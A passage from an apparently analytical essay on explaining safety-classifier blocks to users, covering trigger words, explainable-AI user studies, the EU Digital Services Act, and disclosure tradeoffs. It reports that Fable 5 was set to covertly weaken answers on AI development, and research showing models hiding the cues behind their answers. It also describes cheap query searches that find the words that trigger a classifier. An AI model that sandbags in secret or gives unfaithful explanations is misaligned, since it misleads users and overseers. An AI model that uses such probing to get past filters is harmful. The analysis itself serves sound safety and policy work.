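The nearby version only shows the photographer what to send instead. In the invented data, replacing "shoot" with "film" removes the flag from 110 of the 122 messages. It doesn't explain why, and if a classifier changes its decision after almost any rewording, the next message may need a different edit. An allowed version with the same meaning also doesn't always exist. A virologist could get past Fable 5's classifier by asking about something other than viruses, but that wouldn't answer the original question.

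### How useful a category is depends on the classifier

In June, the biology category predicted Fable 5's decisions fairly well. A user who guessed that every MMLU question in biology, chemistry, medicine or virology would be blocked, and every other question allowed, would have been right for 103 of the 120 questions, or 86%. Always guessing "allowed" would have been right for 64%.

When retraining makes a classifier more precise, the category named in its block notice becomes less informative. If the classifier blocks 90 of 100 biology questions, "biology" describes well what to avoid. If it blocks only 15 after retraining, the same notice gives the user almost no information about how those 15 differ from the other 85. A more precise classifier therefore needs more precise explanations, although fewer users will have a reason to ask for them.

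Some evidence suggests that naming a rule helps people even without identifying any words. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations for a removal had lower odds of another removal later, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, so other differences between users or communities may account for part of the effect. Posters can also check some Reddit rules themselves, such as those on title format, but a user can't check in the same way whether a question counts as dual-use biology.

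### What user studies have found

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people predict a model's decisions better after seeing explanations of its other decisions. The models classified film reviews or estimated people's incomes from tables of personal data. Of the explanation methods tested, only LIME clearly improved predictions, and only for the tables. Highlighting influential words did not clearly help with film reviews, the task closest to moderation. People's ratings of the explanations also did not predict which ones helped them, so a company cannot find out whether its notices work by asking users if they like them.

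In the paper that introduced Anchors, 26 participants predicted new decisions more accurately and with less effort from rules than from LIME's explanations. They could skip cases they felt unsure about, and it is easy to see whether a rule applies. A minimal triggering set has the same advantage, provided the user knows that it may not hold in every text. However, most of the paper's experiment used tables and questions about images. Anchors also brought no clear improvement in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

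Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples as explanations in *Evaluating XAI*, using a system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Only the rules improved participants' understanding of the system, and only slightly. Neither helped participants make better decisions, but both made them more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. An explanation of a block could similarly persuade a user to accept a mistaken decision instead of appealing.

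None of these experiments involved a safety classifier. For a direct test, researchers could show blocked users one of the five forms and then ask them to predict the classifier's decisions on new messages, including some that contain only one word of a triggering pair.

### Can users trust a written reason?

A written reason is the easiest form to read. Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, reason in words before they decide, so an operator could show the user a summary of that reasoning. But a convincing reason may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what led to the decision.

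Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by nudging chatbots towards wrong answers. For example, they arranged the sample questions so that the correct option was always "(A)". Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. When the chatbots explained their answers, they hardly ever mentioned the nudge and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

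Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are several generations old, and the percentages may be different for current ones.

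A guard model with a trigger-word shortcut could behave in the same way. It might flag "We'll shoot the school on Friday" because it contains both "shoot" and "school", then write that the message threatens children. The photographer who sent it would reply that it is about photographs, and might add "with our new camera" to the next message. If mentioning a camera doesn't affect the model's decision, it will block that message too.

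*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of failure. If a chatbot explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers collected such predictions and compared them with the chatbots' actual answers. Predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were often wrong, and explanations that people found more plausible didn't lead to more accurate predictions.

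The same method works for moderation. Readers given the reason "This announces an attack on a school" would predict that the classifier allows the message if it is reworded to refer clearly to photographs. A tester can submit the reworded message to check that prediction. If the reason fails such tests, the operator shouldn't show it to users.

A chatbot explaining a separate classifier's decision can only guess from the text, as users do, unless the operator gives it information about that decision. When Opus takes over a conversation from Fable 5, its explanation for the switch is therefore not evidence about the classifier.

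### What Article 17 requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act gives some users a legal right to an explanation. It applies to hosting services of any size, which store information that users provide, at their request. Examples are web hosts, cloud storage, online marketplaces and social networks. A host must give reasons when it responds to content it considers illegal or contrary to its terms by removing, hiding or demoting the content, cutting off payments, or suspending the service or the user's account.

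The statement of reasons has to include:

- what the host has done, and where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the host used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term of service in question, and why the content conflicts with it
- how the user can challenge the decision

It must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and give the user enough information to appeal effectively. There are exceptions for deceptive bulk advertising, orders from authorities, and users whose contact details the host doesn't have.

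Article 17 doesn't mention scores, highlighted words or triggering sets. If a social network removes the photographer's post, the single word "violence" would hardly explain why the post conflicts with the rules. A sentence such as "We understood this as a threat to shoot people at a school" probably would, and it would give the photographer something to dispute. That sentence could meet the legal requirement even if the classifier had reacted to two words, because the law is meant to let users appeal, which doesn't require them to be able to predict the next decision.

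Fable 5 users can't rely on Article 17 with much confidence. Chatbot companies store conversations, but it is unclear how far that makes them hosting services. Even if it does, sending a question to another model doesn't remove or hide anything the user has stored. A user could argue that the switch suspends part of the service, but that would be a strained reading of the article.

### Why companies hold back detail

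One of Fable 5's original safeguards gave users no notice. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which documents its safety testing, described how Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company announced within two days that it would visibly send such requests to Opus instead.

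*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and expected very few false positives. Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, but it didn't withdraw the argument.

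The argument deserves to be taken seriously because more disclosure could also lead to more wrongful blocks of harmless users. If attackers can see where a classifier's boundary lies, the operator needs a wider safety margin, which means more false positives.

But when a safeguard is hidden, outsiders can't check how many false positives it produces. Famulare could report the "hello!" problem only because the switch to Opus was detectable. A researcher who received weakened answers might have concluded that the model was bad at the task and published that result. A low number of complaints would then not have been evidence that the safeguard was precise.

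Withholding the words that triggered a block protects less than it might seem to if users can see that the block happened. A search that uses only decisions found the two words in a sixteen-word message with nine queries. Anthropic charges for biology refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The sample refusal in its documentation has 412 input tokens, so at $10 per million, nine such queries would cost less than 4 cents. An attacker can easily afford that, but most people with a blocked homework question will never run a search.

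Detailed notices still make an attacker's work easier, especially at scale. Each query gives the operator a chance to notice an attack, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. If a notice named the triggering words, an attacker would need one suspicious query instead of nine. A notice that included a nearby allowed version would help the attacker even more, by supplying text that passes the classifier. The explanation would itself be a jailbreak if the model then answered that text fully.

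The risk of explaining a block therefore depends on both the form of the explanation and the topic. A social network that blocks insults loses little if users learn which phrase caused a flag, because at worst a milder insult gets through. For biological weapons, an operator has good reason to tell the public only which category was flagged and to handle legitimate exceptions through programmes for vetted scientists.

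Even then, the notice could show whether the latest message, an earlier one, a file, or a tool description caused the flag. Attackers who wrote the whole input would learn something from this, but much less than from seeing which words caused the flag. Famulare would have learned in the first session whether "hello!" contributed to it.
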